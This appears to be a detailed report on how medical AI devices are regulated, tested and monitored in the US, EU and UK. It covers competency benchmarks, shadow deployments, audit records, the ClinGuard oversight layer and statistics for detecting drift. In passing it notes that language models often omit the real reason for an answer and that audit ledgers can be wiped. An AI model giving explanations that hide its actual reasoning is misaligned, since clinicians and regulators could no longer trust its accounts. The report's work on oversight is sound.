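Testers can't try every question that a patient might put to a chatbot. The FDA is therefore considering an assessment of competence, modelled on how doctors qualify. It would begin with benchmarking, which means running the device on large sets of prepared cases without involving patients. Testers would examine the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards, and not the foundation model alone. They would choose from ten elements according to the product's use and risk:

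| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Escalation | Recognises emergencies in time, without sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Scope | Resists manipulation, but doesn't refuse proper requests |
| Safety | Uncertainty | Avoids false confidence and defers to clinicians when it should |
| Clinical | Knowledge | Knows current guidelines, drug interactions and contraindications |
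| Clinical | Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions and doesn't settle on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical | Calculation | Adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, and notices implausible values |
| Clinical | Communication | Is understandable, and doesn't pressure users or encourage automation bias |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Gives consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded |
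| Generalisability | Subgroups | Works across demographic groups, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agents | Planning and acting | Notices when a tool fails, and stops for a person before an irreversible step |

None of the ten elements covers whether a device's explanations accurately reflect how it reached its answers. The FDA would judge a device by what it does, which makes sense because language models often omit the real reason for an answer.

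Checking a device's reliability takes more testing than a human exam involves. Suppose a device recognises a certain presentation of a heart attack in 95% of runs. It would probably pass if tested on this case once, but it would wrongly reassure one in 20 patients who described those symptoms. Running the same case 20 times would give testers a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The FDA acknowledges that a foundation model may have been trained on the answers to public benchmarks, that the questions may have become too easy to separate good devices from bad ones, and that the cases may not resemble real patients. The agency is considering whether independent organisations could keep the test sets and do part of the assessment.

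### Five ways to confirm performance

Since benchmark cases may not resemble practice, the FDA would also ask for clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches in increasing order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device:

1. Retrospective evaluation, in which the device processes inputs from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment, as in the Boston study of Epic's sepsis model.
3. Standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients.
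4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. Ranking types of study by strength of evidence can mislead, because they answer different questions. For an autonomous device, a good shadow deployment could be stronger evidence than a prospective study of doctors using the software, because it measures the software alone.

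Another problem is what to compare open-ended answers with. The FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. If a panel would catch every emergency in a test set and the median clinician would miss 10%, a device that missed 8% would meet only the median-clinician standard. Digital Health Insights finds it unclear how an average-clinician standard would fit with questions of liability, or whether it would reassure patients. A device that only matched the median would also do worse than about half of all clinicians, and some of its patients might otherwise have seen one of those clinicians.

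### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at authorisation if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Makers might rerun the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift.

The consultancy Innolitics has argued for this exchange since 2024. It argues that a study before release tests one frozen version on one group of patients, at a cost that can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would benefit from lighter requirements, but the point about unpredicted failures is sound, because no study before release can detect a change that happens a year later.

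That is a reason to monitor every device, but a weaker reason to test less beforehand. Suppose a device makes a serious error with one patient in 1,000 and treats 10,000 patients a month. About ten patients will be affected before the first monthly review. Shadow deployment on 3,000 patients would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such error, which someone checking the outputs could have found before any patient was harmed. Relying on monitoring in place of some testing seems reasonable for advice about poison ivy but hard to defend for stroke treatment, where monitoring would reveal the error too late to help the patient.

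Lenz doubts the FDA will go through with it. The agency has said in earlier guidance that data collected after release could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She thinks the new monitoring duties may also require new legal powers.

Monitoring is harder when a device's maker doesn't control the model it uses. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that limited information about foundation models makes it difficult to attribute an error to the device itself. The FDA proposes a voluntary file in which the owner of a foundation model would confidentially describe its architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the owner's permission. The file would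 give the regulator information that is otherwise secret, but it wouldn't make the model any less complex. Hospitals still wouldn't see the file, and the FDA recognises that model owners have little incentive to disclose anything.

### Should regulators treat software like a doctor?

The idea of assessing competence draws on several recent proposals, including a licensing framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026. The comparison is with medical training, in which students pass exams, practise under supervision, gain independence gradually and are reassessed later. By this reasoning, software that accepts any question should not have to be tested on every possible case, since doctors are not tested on every possible patient.

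The analogy is a good argument for supervising in stages. In one respect it fits software better than people, because a maker can repeat the whole exam every night.

It gives much weaker grounds for trusting exam results. Examiners can judge a doctor's overall competence from a few hundred questions because people who answer them correctly usually have other abilities that the exam doesn't test. This link is unreliable in language models. In tests by Afolabi and colleagues, a misleading hint ruined ChatGPT's high score on licensing-style questions, whereas a doctor who knew the material that well would rarely be swayed by one line of text.

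A faulty model can also harm more patients than a careless doctor because it repeats the same mistake wherever it is in use. And while a licensed doctor remains much the same from one day to the next, a software update can replace the model that was tested.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, as described in its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, where the answer is "Not AI". But the AMA accepts much of the reasoning behind such a licence. In October 2026 it released a framework for AI agents in which clinical authority "should be earned through evidence", according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Under the framework, health care providers should define what an agent may do and who oversees it, and revise both as evidence accumulates.

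Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and fear confusion among regulators. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Software that prescribes a drug arguably falls under both, so Utah could suspend its own licensing rules for its pilots but not federal device law.

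### The comments and Washington's other plans

The FDA received more than 500 comments by the October deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them, and warns that poorly judged rules could delay useful products. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA called for oversight in proportion to risk, a principle that nearly everyone supports, though they disagree about how to categorize particular products.

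The providers' argument is strong for faults in the model but weaker for faults in its use. A developer knows far more than a clinic about the software's training, but only the clinic knows whether its photographs are badly lit.

On 13 November 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) published a roadmap for clinical AI, which the administration calls "clinical super intelligence". The National Law Review describes the roadmap as aspirational and non-binding. CMS supports assessment of competence and wants a national standard to replace differing state laws. The FDA's approach might also override state requirements that conflict with it. That would leave states less room to impose stricter rules and perhaps to try experiments like Utah's.

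CMS proposes to judge AI by whether it is "better than today", given the flaws of existing care. That standard is fair if "today" means what would actually happen to the patient. Someone who can't get an appointment for three months may well be better off with imperfect software. But its roadmap cites a study in which a Microsoft system diagnosed 85.5% of difficult cases correctly and practising physicians about 20%. The doctors in that study worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so they weren't providing the care that patients get today.

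CMS decides what Medicare pays for, but it doesn't authorise devices. Guaranteed payment could speed the adoption of AI devices and change how doctors and hospitals deliver care (Bettelheim, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, 2026). CMS also plans to work with the FDA on collecting data about devices in use (ExecutiveGov, *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, 2026). If CMS made payment conditional on such data, hospitals would have a much stronger reason to collect them. Some health officials worry that the government is moving too fast on too little evidence and that Silicon Valley investors have too much influence (Jewett, *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns*).

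Congress may settle some of the legal questions. Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, has released a draft bill that would divide responsibility for AI health products between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. The bill would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 1 December 2026. Faster review would bring patients better versions sooner but leave less time to test each one.

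### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union regulates medical AI through its Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act of 2024. The Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment also needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to check devices. The AI Act treats AI devices that need this certificate as high-risk and adds further duties.

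Four of these duties are relevant to opaque systems. The system must automatically log events throughout its life, so that others can trace how it operated. It must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly, and its instructions must state its accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable risks. People must be able to oversee it. The maker must collect and analyse data on its performance after release.

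The transparency duty doesn't require a faithful explanation of each output. The Act mentions technical means of explaining outputs only "where applicable", so a maker can comply by telling users how accurate the system is for different groups of people and when not to trust it.

The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them, if the decision rests on a system from a list of high-risk uses. The list includes the triage of emergency patients, but not medical devices in general. The right could therefore cover a patient whom software sends to the back of the queue in an emergency department, but not one whose cancer an imaging device missed. EU data-protection law separately entitles people to meaningful information about decisions that a machine makes alone.

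The Act specifies what reviewers need in more detail than American law does. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Hospitals must assign this work to people with suitable competence, training and authority. These duties resemble the four conditions for meaningful oversight that van de Sande and colleagues proposed, except that the Act contains little about reviewers' time.

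The EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each case. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification. An autonomous device can therefore comply if, for example, staff can switch it off and someone reviews its results regularly.

Makers can combine the documents and monitoring plan that the AI Act requires with those that device law already requires, and the notified body checks both together. The Act also has a counterpart to the American change control plan. If the maker of a system that keeps learning describes future changes at the first assessment, those changes don't trigger a new assessment.

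Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Device law applies in the meantime. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, so hospitals may keep using older opaque software that never had to meet them.

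Medical devices may become exempt from some of the duties. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising device law to move devices to a part of the AI Act's product list where most high-risk duties don't apply directly. The Commission could then write similar requirements into device law. Supporters say this would remove a second layer of paperwork, but patients would lose the Act's provisions on oversight and logging until the replacements existed.

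### The United Kingdom's AI Airlock and national commission

The United Kingdom has no AI act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies device regulations derived from older EU law. These regulations place much decision-support software in the lowest class, where makers assess their own compliance, so an opaque program that advises on treatment could reach British clinics with less outside scrutiny than the EU would require. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents.

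Since 2024, the MHRA has been looking for better rules through its AI Airlock. Companies bring real products, and the agency works with them, the health service and other experts on problems that existing rules handle badly. The pilot examined fabricated output from language models, explainability and monitoring after release, and a second phase covered seven more technologies. Unlike Utah's agreements, the Airlock doesn't suspend any rules, and taking part doesn't earn a product approval. Its results can inform guidance, but they come from a few products whose makers volunteered.

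In September 2025, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework. The commission gathered evidence from December 2025 to February 2026. It asked whether present rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as AI systems change, and how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, health care organisations and clinicians. The FDA has raised much the same questions. In 2023, the two agencies and Canada's regulator published joint principles on change control plans.

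### Explanation, reviewer or proof

The rules differ most in what they accept as a substitute for understanding the model:

| Rules | Explanation | Reviewer for each case | Proof of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | A basis the clinician can review | Yes | Not required by the FDA |
| US device law | No general requirement | Only if the intended use includes one | Yes, often by comparison with an earlier device |
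| FDA discussion paper (not binding) | No | No, but autonomy calls for more evidence | Yes, before and after release |
| EU device law and AI Act (from 2028) | Enough information to interpret outputs | No, but people must be able to oversee the system | Yes |
| British device law | No general requirement | No | Yes, but makers of low-class software assess it themselves |

Under the American exemption, a less accurate product can face less scrutiny than a more accurate one. A company whose dosing software uses an opaque model fails the fourth criterion and has to give the FDA evidence that the software works, while a company whose software uses a formula that doctors can read doesn't have to show the FDA anything. The only legal safeguard for the exempt product is a doctor who reads the formula and notices when it is wrong. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases even though its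 formula was readable and clinicians were reviewing its alerts.

The FDA often requires makers of assistive software that reads images to test whether radiologists do better with it, by having them read the same scans with and without the software. Makers of exempt software don't have to run this test. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to reject a wrong output, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often they do.

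American and European regulators have already allowed autonomous devices based on their performance, without requiring an explanation or a reviewer. The FDA authorised LumineticsCore based on its accuracy in a trial, and ChestLink obtained its European approval before the AI Act existed.

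## Testing and monitoring methods, and what they can detect

When a regulator accepts proof of performance in place of an explanation, it relies on tests that ended before most hospitals bought the product. Each hospital still has to check that the software works on its own patients and keeps working. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields got worse over time, though it warns that this isn't an estimate for pathology tools.

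A hypothetical hospital group buys an opaque program to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Of the patients, 2% have the disease, and the maker reports that the program's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Radiologists will see the program's results at first, but the group hopes to let it report normal X-rays on its own later.

### From local validation to retirement

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes that a system advance only if it meets criteria fixed beforehand. Each move would need named clinical and technical owners, a way to go back and a list of unresolved risks. In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, the authority to deploy belongs to the hospital and not the vendor, and the overseeing committee includes clinicians, data scientists and legal experts. For the X-ray program, such a plan might be:

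| Step | What staff measure | Who decides | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation on past X-rays | Accuracy by patient group and scanner, number of flags | Committee | Sensitivity below the agreed minimum, overall or in one group |
| Shadow deployment | The same on new patients, plus missing or late data | Committee | An unexplained drop from the earlier results |
| Limited release at one site | Overrides, reading time, follow-up scans, missed cancers | Committee, but the head of radiology can suspend use at once | A serious error, or more flags than staff can handle |
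| Wider release | The same at each site and after each update | Committee and each site's head of radiology | A site crosses a preset limit |
| Retirement | Whether the program still helps, and whether staff can work without it | Committee | No safe replacement yet |

Past X-rays are convenient for testing because the hospital already knows which patients had cancer. But stored images may differ from the ones the software will receive in use. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past cases but 0.50 in a shadow deployment, where it classified every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

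Most of the problem came from the file format. The team had trained the model on JPEG images and was now giving it PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 on another group of patients. The team found the fault by running the model on live data and comparing the images, without tracing how the model reached any prediction.

Some shadow deployments are less informative. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking outputs against patients' true condition in the clinic. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence a major gap. London's argument for prioritizing tested accuracy over explanation depends on local evidence.

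A shadow deployment has to last until staff know what happened to the patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital. Researchers at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital ran it on 1,052 admissions over six months and could check each prediction when the child was discharged. A cancer missed by an X-ray program might not be found for a year, so staff would have to wait or arrange extra scans for some of the patients the program cleared.

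Limited release tests how radiologists respond once they can see the program's results. One suitable design is a stepped-wedge trial, in which sites start using the software at randomly chosen times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends setting an alert budget beforehand. For every 1,000 patients, the X-ray program would flag 116, 18 of them correctly and 98 wrongly. If the hospital can offer only 80 follow-up scans, it should change the threshold or stop before patients who need a scan have to wait for one.

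Earlier test results may no longer apply after a model is updated. *Beyond overall accuracy*, on tuberculosis screening, recommends comparing a new version with the old one in shadow mode and keeping the option to revert. *AEGIS* proposes fixed rules that approve a new version, approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review or reject it. In a trial run with a sepsis model, one version got only conditional approval because of differences between sites, and another went to clinical review because it did worse than a fixed reference. A fixed reference helps detect gradual decline, since ten updates that each lower sensitivity by one percentage point could all look acceptable when compared only with the previous version.

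Hospitals have published less about how they withdraw software. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy in a large health system. "Retirement" here means removing software that the hospital no longer needs, rather than software that performs badly. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models. The hospital group should keep the X-ray program's records after switching it off, because a cancer the program missed may appear later.

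### The audit record

To investigate such a cancer, the group would need a record made when the program read the X-ray, with the outcome added later:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The image file exactly as the program received it | Whether the image was faulty or cropped |
| Model and prompt version | Version 3.2, no prompt | Which software to rerun |
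| Output | No suspicious finding | What the radiologist saw |
| Stated confidence | 0.93 | Whether the program should have escalated the case |
| Action taken | Reported as normal | Whether the output affected care |
| Human override | None | Whether anyone disagreed |
| Outcome | Lung cancer diagnosed 11 months later | Whether the output may have been wrong |

The investigator can then rerun version 3.2 on the saved image. If the program clears it again, she can change one thing at a time, such as the cropping or the threshold, to see what would have produced a flag. She can also run images from similar patients to find out whether the miss was isolated. If version 3.2 flags the image this time, either the record is wrong or something else in the hospital's computer systems affected the original result.

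Replay is harder with a language model from an outside supplier. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new versions, organisations adjust prompts (the instructions sent with each case), and the documents a model uses change. A hospital can save its prompts and documents, but not a model it reaches over the internet. If the supplier withdraws or alters that model, the investigator can test only its replacement, which may not make the same mistake.

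Language models can also give different answers to the same question, because they usually choose each word partly at random. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of runs. If an investigator replays the case 20 times, there is a 67% chance that she never sees the advice. Failing to reproduce an error is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen, and the saved output is better evidence than a replay. Agents that adapt by themselves would make errors even harder to reproduce. Dinc and Ardic warn in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that continuous adaptation without oversight reduces reproducibility and complicates accountability.

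### ClinGuard

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose ClinGuard, a separate software layer that records and checks an AI assistant's planned actions. In their main example, the assistant, a language model, drafts a referral to find a nursing-home place for a patient leaving hospital. ClinGuard then applies fixed rules to check that the assistant has permission, that each claim cites a source, that hospital policy allows the step, that the paperwork is complete and that a named person is responsible. It approves the step, returns it for revision, or blocks it and alerts staff.

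Each record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the previous record, so if someone changes an old entry, the hash in the next record no longer matches it. Someone with enough access could still delete the latest entries or replace the whole ledger without causing a mismatch. Wu and colleagues therefore want the hospital to deposit the latest hash regularly with an outside witness.

The researchers tested a working version of ClinGuard on synthetic patients and existing hospital records. They inserted five kinds of fault into the assistant's proposals, such as an invented policy or out-of-date patient information. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic cases and 87.4% of 500 in the hospital records, and its checks took up less than 1% of the processing time. But the researchers derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so naturally occurring errors may be harder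 to catch. ClinGuard also approved none of the proposals, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the test could not measure how often it would approve a sound plan.

Other parts exist only as a specification, including the connection that would send approved actions to a commercial record system. The system has controls that reduce the assistant's autonomy when problems appear, but nobody has tested these controls in live care. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the system benefits patients, and they plan a stepped-wedge trial at Duke Health. Duke University has filed a provisional patent application on the methods, which names three of the researchers as inventors.

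### How many patients it takes to notice a decline

Suppose the X-ray program's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The group wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the test's power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of patients with confirmed cancer that it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.84\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 86$$

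The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. Since 2% of patients have cancer, the hospitals have to screen about 4,300 people to include 86 cases. Detecting a fall to 85% would take 316 cases, or 15,800 people. To detect the larger fall in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients, the hospitals would have to screen about 43,000 people.

These totals assume that the group finds every cancer, including those the program missed. Counting flags is easier, but the share of patients flagged would fall only from 11.6% to 11.4%, because most flags are false alarms both before and after the decline. Detecting that difference with the same power would take about 200,000 patients.

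Repeated testing increases the risk of false alarms. If the group ran a test every month at the 5% level, a program that never changed would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Control charts, which *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* traces to industrial manufacturing, reduce this risk by setting wider limits. Staff plot each month's result and investigate if it falls outside the normal range, often three standard deviations either side of the average. With 86 cancers a month and an average sensitivity of 90%, the lower limit would be about 80%. If sensitivity then fell to 80%, only about half of the monthly results would cross that limit.

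A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting a small decline that persists. If $m_t$ is the number of cancers missed in month $t$, staff calculate

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + m_t - k)$$

and investigate when $S_t$ passes a chosen limit. Suppose the group sees 20 cancers a month. It should miss two at 90% sensitivity and four at 80%, so it sets $k$ at 3 and the limit at 5. If it misses 4, 3, 5, 4 and 5 cancers over five months, the sum goes from 1 to 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the chart raises an alarm. No single month would have crossed a limit of three standard deviations, which is about six misses. ClinGuard's design includes a CUSUM, and staff would restart it from a new baseline whenever the model or the rules change.

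### Late outcomes

Even a good chart is slow to reveal a problem if it has to wait a year for cancer diagnoses. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) looked for earlier warnings in four AI systems in routine use at a large health care organisation. Missing inputs and delayed data were early signs of trouble, and were more strongly associated with worse performance than changes in the patients were. Calibration also often worsened before the AUROC did. For example, patients whom a model gives a 20% risk may start having the event 30% of the time, even though the model still ranks them correctly. The study covers only four anonymous systems in one organisation, but its advice is easy to follow because a computer can count missing blood tests on the day they go missing.

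*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls for separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for worse performance. AEGIS tests for drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of last year's patients were under 60 and 55% of this year's are, the gap at age 60 is 0.15. The test needs no diagnoses, so it can run every week. But younger patients may be just as easy to diagnose, so a change in the data is a reason to check some diagnoses and doesn't prove that the model has got worse. A model can also get worse while its inputs look the same, and this test would not detect that.

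### When a correct alert prevents the event

A model that predicts an avoidable event can appear less accurate when staff act on its alerts and prevent the event. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model alerts staff to 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 40%. Staff treat the patients with alerts and prevent half of the 80 events. The hospital's records now show 60 events, 40 with an alert and 20 without. Sensitivity appears to have fallen to 67% and positive predictive value to 20%, although the model hasn't changed. If the hospital switched the model off because of these figures, 40 more patients in every 1,000 would deteriorate.

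Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms and positive predictive value about 65% too low. Their correction adds back the events that the alerts prevented:

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{events without an alert}}{\text{observed events} + \text{prevented events}}$$

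In the example, this gives 1 − 20/(60 + 40), or 80%. The hospital can't count prevented events directly, so it has to estimate them from how many more patients staff treated after the alerts began and how well the treatment works. If doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, a careless analysis will underestimate the treatment's benefit. The method also handles only one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

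The hospital could instead hide the alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. This prevents the alerts' effect on care from distorting the result, but it is hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. Monitoring the negative predictive value is a partial alternative that doesn't require hiding alerts. If the alerts are the only way the model affects care, patients without one receive the same treatment as before, so this value stays at 97.5% in the example.

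### Benchmarks, clinicians and a second AI

A hospital can run the same test cases through its AI software every night at little cost. If the score drops, the software has probably changed, perhaps because a supplier replaced the model without telling anyone. But because the cases stay the same, the test won't detect errors that arise when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing different patients.

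Clinicians who review a random sample of recent cases can detect those problems, although small samples, such as those in Utah's pilots, miss rare errors. Reviewers also make mistakes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI and human staff extracted hospital quality data from records. Human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between them. Reviewers should therefore judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, and someone else should settle disagreements.

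A second AI can check every case instead of a sample. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose a chain in which cheap language models sort the cases, a mid-priced one looks for discrepancies and the most capable one examines anything doubtful. Only unresolved or high-risk cases reach a person. This could keep false alarms from overwhelming staff, but the paper does not test the design, and all three authors list an affiliation with the company healthPrecision.

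As with the traffic-light warnings tested on physicians, a second AI that checks the first is less useful if it makes the same mistakes. Suppose the main AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the checker catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share. If the two shared no errors, 10 would go undetected. If they shared 30, the checker would miss those 30 and 4 of the other 20, for a total of 34.

A hospital can test whether two models make the same mistakes by giving both of them cases with known answers. If each is wrong on 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 0.25%. If both are wrong on 3%, the second model is a poor check on the first. Choosing a second model from another company may help, but giving it different information, such as a blood test that the first model never saw, probably helps more. ClinGuard relies mainly on fixed rules instead of a second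 language model, so it is less likely to repeat the assistant's mistakes, but it can catch only what someone wrote a rule for. It is also designed to raise an alarm if it starts approving everything.

### What monitoring loses when software acts alone

While radiologists read every X-ray, their disagreements with the program are a free source of possible errors. Once it reports normal X-rays alone, the group loses most of them:

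| Evidence | Radiologist reads every X-ray | Program reports normal X-rays alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late data | Immediate | Immediate |
| Benchmark score | After each run | After each run |
| Scan results of flagged patients | Within weeks | Within weeks |
| Disagreement with a "normal" result | In every case where it occurs | Only in cases that staff sample |
| Cancer in a patient the program cleared | Sometimes when the radiologist reads the X-ray | Often only when the patient falls ill |

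Disagreements between clinicians and an AI are imperfect evidence of its accuracy, even in assistive use. Poursoltan and colleagues note that clinicians may leave an AI's text unedited because it is accurate or because they barely read it. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* suggests separating override rates by seniority and role. If senior radiologists reject many of the AI's flags and junior ones accept nearly all of them, the juniors may be relying on it too much.

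For software that acts alone, Poursoltan and colleagues would monitor how often it escalates cases, how much work it leaves for staff and what happens to patients afterwards. None of these measures quickly reveals a cancer in a case the program didn't escalate. The group could have radiologists recheck 200 cleared X-rays a month. Even if the radiologists never missed a cancer, they would find none in 64% of months if the program's sensitivity were 90%, and in 40% of months if it were 80%. One month's sample would therefore be weak evidence of whether sensitivity had declined.

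The group has better options if it plans for them before removing the radiologist. It could send a random tenth of all X-rays to radiologists who don't know the program's answer, and match the names of cleared patients against later cancer diagnoses. Automatic treatment is harder to monitor because, if software treats every patient it flags, the hospital has no untreated flagged patients to compare them with.

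### Incident reports, shared registries and small hospitals

Staff also notice errors that no monitoring chart tracks, such as a report attached to the wrong patient. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* therefore recommends that hospitals decide before deployment how staff will report incidents. Staff should attach the audit record to each incident report so that an investigator can replay the case. Even one serious report can justify suspending the software while someone looks for other incidents.

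Pooling records would help small hospitals most. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a month would need 43 months to screen the 4,300 patients in the earlier calculation, and the maker may have updated the program several times by then. A shared registry of 43 such hospitals would have enough patients in a month, but every hospital would have to record the program version and define outcomes in the same way. The registry's average could also hide a fault at one hospital. If sensitivity fell to 40% there and stayed at 90% at the others, the average would still be about 89%. Each hospital would therefore still have to monitor its own inputs.

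Hospitals might be able to pool results without sharing patients' records. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tests whether monitoring across sites is feasible, but only in a computer simulation.

Monitoring is a burden even for large institutions. Staff interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* said that most monitoring was ad hoc. One, at a major academic medical centre, recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything" and that the first improvement was an annual check. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release, so institutions can't always rely on makers to do it.

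Much of the cost of testing and monitoring is skilled labour. Rereading 4,300 X-rays at two minutes each would take a radiologist 143 hours, and some cancers would still need a scan to confirm. Automated checks need staff as well. Wu and colleagues say every rule in ClinGuard needs an owner and regular review, and each new hospital must first test the rules against its own record system. ClinGuard also blocks all actions if it can't verify a policy or write to its ledger, so a hospital needs staff who can take over when that happens.

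*Beyond overall accuracy* proposes a smaller set of measures for places with few resources: a log of versions, a count of referrals, periodic checks of randomly chosen patients and preset triggers for escalation. A small hospital could probably manage this for an assistive program whose results a radiologist also reads. The measures would offer little protection if the program cleared patients alone, because a fall in sensitivity would barely change the log or the referral count, and the random checks would include few patients with cancer. Such a hospital could delay autonomous use until the maker or a shared registry can follow the patients the program clears.
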